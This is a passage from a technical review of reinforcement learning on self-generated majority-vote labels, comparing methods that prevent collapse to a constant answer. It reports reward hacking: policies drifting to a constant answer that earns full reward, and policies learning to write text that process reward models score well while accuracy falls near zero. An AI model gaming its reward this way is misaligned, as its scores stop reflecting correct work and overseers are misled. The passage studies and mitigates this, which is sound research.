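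A direct test would train two peers on DAPO-14k for at least 1,000 steps and track how many questions get the same majority answer from both. A second test would fine-tune both peers to answer 0 slightly too often before training them, then repeat the run with one peer biased towards 0 and the other towards 1. The two-answer model predicts that the shared bias can grow while the questions are undecided, and that the opposing biases fade.

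A version that needs less compute could use the small Transformer Ding used to study self-agreement. Removing the shared direction from that network prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Researchers could train two such networks on each other's labels, with the shared direction in one or both, to test whether a peer without that direction is enough to prevent collapse.

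## Runs that prevent collapse without decoupling the check

Two methods have prevented collapse while the policy still voted on its own answers to produce the labels, one in language models and one in a small Transformer. Both interfere with the way a common answer spreads between questions. The case for decoupling assumes that collapse happens because the policy controls both the answers and the labels, but these results imply that this control is not the whole cause.

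### Rewarding the reasoning but not the answer

*Don't Peek at the Answer* introduces outcome masking, which changes the update and leaves the source of the labels alone. It drops the tokens inside the answer box, so for a rollout with reasoning $c$ and final answer $a$ the update becomes

$$\hat A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \hat A\, \nabla_\theta \bigl[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)\bigr].$$

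The method also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with the share of rollouts that give the same answer. In the earlier group of eight, where five rollouts ended in 15, two in the correct 12 and one in 9, the rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The advantages are then +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, so training still favours the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. To make the shares less noisy, the policy also reads its rollouts in pairs and gives a short answer after each pair, which adds 56 votes from the same policy to the original eight.

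The argument that this prevents a common answer starts from the last layer of the network. The score of answer $k$ on question $x$ is

$$\ell_k(x) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}(x) + b_k,$$

where $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the network's internal state just before the answer. The bias $b_k$ is the same for every question, which makes it a shared direction. Under majority voting, the group of eight pushes $b_{15}$ up by 0.48 and pushes $b_{12}$ and $b_9$ down by 0.32 and 0.16, in units of the step size. The answer 15 then becomes more likely on all questions and wins more votes. Masking removes this push. A policy could still reach a common answer by changing its reasoning, but the penalty for leaving the reference model adds up over tokens, so rewriting a long solution costs far more than changing one number in a box.

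The proof has two weak points. First, digits also occur in the reasoning, where they use the same biases, so $b_k$ still changes. Second, the proof assumes that a collapsed policy would change a constant fraction of its reasoning, but a policy could change only a few tokens by ending every solution with "so the answer is 0". A constant answer still earns full reward. Masking makes such an answer harder to reach, but only experiments can show whether it is hard enough to prevent collapse.

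### Ten passes through MATH

The main runs trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems for six passes, or 348 steps. The table shows average scores on nine tests, using the best checkpoint for each method that collapsed.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Co-rewarding, paraphrase version | 34.74 | 30.48 | 41.25 |
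| Outcome masking | 35.19 | 31.21 | 43.25 |
| Answer key | 35.55 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The gains over the best majority-vote checkpoint are modest, but training is much more stable. In runs extended to ten passes, about 580 steps, majority voting fell to near-zero accuracy while the masked run stayed close to the answer-key run. Removing only the mask brought the collapse back. The paraphrase version of Co-rewarding also degenerated in the extended runs, drifting towards high-entropy output. Its earlier stability on MATH therefore seems to have depended partly on stopping training within 220 steps.

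Other measurements support the explanation. Under majority voting, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, declined gradually at half, and collapsed rapidly at three quarters. In Ding's model, scaling the shared parameter's update by a factor $w$ multiplies the critical number of questions by $1/w$, as long as each question still sharpens at full speed through its reasoning. A weight of 0.25 would quadruple that number, but it would also slow the common drift to a quarter of its speed, so some of the apparent stability could be delayed collapse.

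An outside source of reward did not prevent collapse by itself. *Don't Peek at the Answer* also tested three process reward models, which are trained separately to grade the steps of a solution. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 training steps. The policy can learn to write text that scores well because these models grade what it writes, whereas a frozen teacher's label depends only on the question.

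### A wrong majority survives the mask

Masking should help little when the majority answer to a single question is wrong. If the reasoning fully determines the answer, then $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c) = 0$ and the mask removes nothing. The policy puts more probability on whichever reasoning leads to the majority answer, as it does under self-agreement.

The runs that trained directly on test questions, without their answers, fit this expectation. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, outcome masking raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 4.4% to 12.7%, but the number of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from nine to six.

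*Don't Peek at the Answer* offers more hopeful evidence from 3,795 training questions on which the first eight rollouts were all wrong. By the end of training, about 65% of these questions had received at least one correct rollout. This share is cumulative, so it can include questions that the model solved once and later got wrong again. The eight wrong rollouts may also have disagreed with each other, so many of these questions may never have had a strong wrong majority. Still, the result shows that the model can recover on a question through what it learns elsewhere, which also happens under plain majority voting.

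Recovery looks much less likely once the votes have settled on a wrong answer. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems under majority voting in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. More problems went from correct to incorrect than the model newly learned to solve, and the damage was irreversible once the vote had settled on a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025 with almost no correct labels. Its rollouts became nearly unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero. Tracking individual problems in the same way with outcome masking would show whether masking changes these outcomes.

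### Removing the shared direction from a small Transformer

Ding tested the role of the shared direction more directly. The task was to read six digits and answer + if the first three had a larger sum than the last three, and − otherwise. A two-layer Transformer first trained briefly on correct labels, reaching 82% to 92% accuracy, and then trained on its own majority votes, with three rollouts per question. The experiment included 924 runs, each with 100 passes through a set of 16 to 2,048 questions.

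In some of the networks, Ding made the output antisymmetric. If $h(x)$ is the ordinary output and $\bar x$ is the same question with its two halves swapped, the answer depends on

$$z(x) = h(x) - h(\bar x).$$

Swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, so this form suits the task. It also cancels any change that adds the same amount to $h$ on every input. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable bias to $z$. The strength in the table is the bias's effect on an answer relative to the total effect of the network's other weights.

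| Network | Runs | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 252 | 190 |
| Antisymmetric output | 168 | 0 |
| Antisymmetric output, shared bias of strength 0.3 | 168 | 132 |
| Antisymmetric output, shared bias of strength 1 or 3 | 336 | 335 |

The policy generated its own labels in all 924 runs, so its control of both the answers and the labels cannot by itself explain which runs collapsed. In the two-answer model, whatever the source of the labels, a common push grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared direction. Decoupling changes the factor that multiplies $\lambda^2$, while the antisymmetric output brings $\lambda$ close to zero.

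The antisymmetric output removes a path, but it also makes a constant answer over all inputs impossible, because the network cannot give the same answer to a question and its mirror image. Ding also counted a run as collapsed only if one answer covered more than three quarters of the training questions, so a network that learned a wrong rule with balanced answers would not count as collapsed.

The theory was worse at predicting which ordinary networks would collapse. For one confident network, it predicted that a common push would barely grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

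### Rewarding a spread of answers across the batch

A constant answer is also easy to penalise directly, because it shows up in the answers to a whole batch. Ding's marginal-entropy bonus adds $\beta H(\bar p)$ to the objective, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of + over the batch and

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p).$$

The bonus is largest when the batch as a whole is evenly split between + and −. Individual questions can still become certain, as long as their answers balance. If a common push moves all questions towards +, the bonus pushes back, and the growth rate of the push falls from $\eta\lambda^2 F'$ to

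$$\eta\lambda^2\bigl(F' - 4\beta\,[p(1-p)]^2\bigr).$$

Any $\beta$ above 0.5 makes this negative at every level of confidence. In simulations of the two-answer model, no run with $\beta \ge 0.5$ collapsed, and accuracy stayed at 78%.

In the Transformer, the bonus prevented collapse to a constant answer but did not preserve accuracy. Seven of eight runs collapsed without it, two of eight at $\beta = 0.25$, and none of 24 at $\beta \geq 0.5$. The networks in those 24 runs ended up confident and used both answers about equally, but their accuracy was near chance. Their answers matched no simple feature of the digits more than 58% of the time.

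Ding traces this to other patterns in which many questions move together. A pattern's eigenvalue measures how strongly training moves the answers along it. The eigenvalue was 14,500 for the uniform shift towards one answer and 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300 for the next patterns, compared with an average of 94 for a question's effect on itself. Those next patterns push some questions towards + and others towards −, so the batch stays balanced and the bonus does not respond. When the bonus suppresses the uniform shift, the strongest remaining pattern grows instead. The bonus would also be harmful where one answer really is much more common than the others.

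### Penalties within one question and across questions

Apart from Ding's small Transformer, no published training run of 2025 or 2026 appears to penalise a model for giving the same answer to unrelated questions. Most penalties in this literature act on one question at a time. *RESTRAIN* (2025) makes every rollout less likely when agreement on a question is low, but this penalty doesn't apply to a constant answer, because agreement is then complete. The method might still delay collapse, because it gives less weight to questions on which the reference model is inconsistent, and in Ding's model undecided questions amplify a shared push. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses entropy bonuses, higher sampling temperatures and similar measures, but only for the answers to a single problem.

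Two methods from peer prediction come closer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores an answer by how much it helps an expert model predict another model's answer to the same question,

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

and uses the score for training as well as evaluation. The subtraction removes agreement that the expert already expected. If two models always answer 0 and the expert knows this, they gain nothing. If the expert does not expect 0, seeing one model's 0 can still help it predict the other's, and the constant answer earns a positive score.

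*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) does compare answers across questions. For two agents and two possible answers, it uses the determinant of the table of their joint answers. The determinant is 0 if both agents give the same answer to every question, and 0.09 if each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors and balanced questions. The method assumes that separately run models answer independently given the correct answer, which conflicts with the high rates of matching errors that Kim and colleagues measured.

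### Adding some verified labels

Runs that mix in correct answers are easier to find. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with majority-vote labels. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Training became stable when they left out the questions with wrong labels, even though the policy still wrote all the remaining labels. This filtering requires an answer key, so it helps identify the cause of the collapse but isn't a practical fix. It also removes the reward for drifting towards a constant answer, because most labels that match that answer are wrong and are filtered out.

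They then corrected only a limited number of labels, and training still collapsed when they chose the questions at random. This is consistent with the peer-prediction result that a small chance of meeting a trusted reporter is enough to favour honesty, because that result concerns which strategies are stable, not where training leads. If 20% of the labels are verified and 2.4% of the correct answers are 1, a policy that always answers 1 earns a reward of about 0.80, while a correct policy earns 1. But once all of the first policy's rollouts are 1, a verified label other than 1 produces no update. Extending the two-answer model to random verification gives a similar result. When the leading answer has probability 0.62 and is right on 80% of questions, randomly verifying 20% of the labels lowers the initial growth rate of a common push only from 0.096 to 0.070.

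The choice of questions to label made a large difference. The best criterion was the distance between the advantages computed from the correct label and those computed from the majority vote. In the group of eight, where the correct answer 12 is present but outvoted, the distance is 5.3. It would be 2.8 if the correct answer appeared in no rollout, and 0 if all eight rollouts agreed on a wrong answer. The criterion therefore favors questions where a label can still change the policy. Computing the distance requires the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to estimate it before labelling, and discarded questions that looked unreliable but not worth labelling. With verified labels for 20% of the questions, this method beat majority voting across several model families and came much closer to the results of training with the full answer key.

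Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, also found that mixing labelled and unlabelled questions achieves little on its own. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions with an entropy reward to 1,000 labelled ones raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, while their own method raised it by 3.2. Their method uses an unlabelled question only if agreement on it changes over training the way accuracy does on the labelled questions. During a collapse, agreement rises while accuracy on labelled questions falls, so this comparison could expose a shared drift that agreement alone would hide.

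### Combining these methods with a paraphrase check

A model that always gives the same answer gets full reward from a paraphrase check, so the check needs to be paired with a mechanism that acts on something other than wording. The table compares the options with two forms of decoupling.

| Method | What it changes | Does a new constant answer keep full reward? | Can a wrong majority on one question survive? |
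|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase check | Source of the label | Yes | Yes, if both wordings produce it |
| Frozen teacher | Source of the label | No | Yes, if the teacher shares it |
| Outcome masking | Tokens that the reward can change | Yes, but it is harder to reach | Yes |
| Antisymmetric output | Answers that the network can give | It is impossible over all inputs | Yes |
| Marginal-entropy bonus | Objective for the whole batch | No, it loses the bonus | Yes |
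| Some verified labels | Labels on those questions | No | Yes, on the other questions |

The marginal-entropy bonus is the most direct complement to a paraphrase check. The bonus suppresses the constant answer, while the paraphrases suppress patterns that depend on wording, including some that could take over once the constant answer is gone. In the two-answer model, the bonus would need $\beta$ above 0.75, compared with 0.5 under self-agreement, to offset the faster growth of a common push. Neither the bonus nor the paraphrases would suppress shortcuts that survive rewording and use many different answers. For questions with many possible answers, the peer-prediction deduction for common labels fits better than the bonus because it does not require all answers to be equally frequent.

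Outcome masking is easier to add because it changes only the update, not the labels. It would block the most direct way of reaching a constant answer, though such an answer would still be rewarded. *Don't Peek at the Answer* compares masking with the paraphrase version of Co-rewarding but does not combine them. DAPO-14k would be a good test for either combination, because training with the paraphrase check alone collapsed there.

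The antisymmetric output also suggests pairing each question with an edited version whose answer must change in a known way. An edited version that asks for one more than the original answer would catch any policy that gives exactly the same answer to everything. The edit has to be chosen carefully. Doubling every length in a geometry problem should double a length in the answer, but a policy that always answers 0 would pass, and so would one that returns the largest number in the question.
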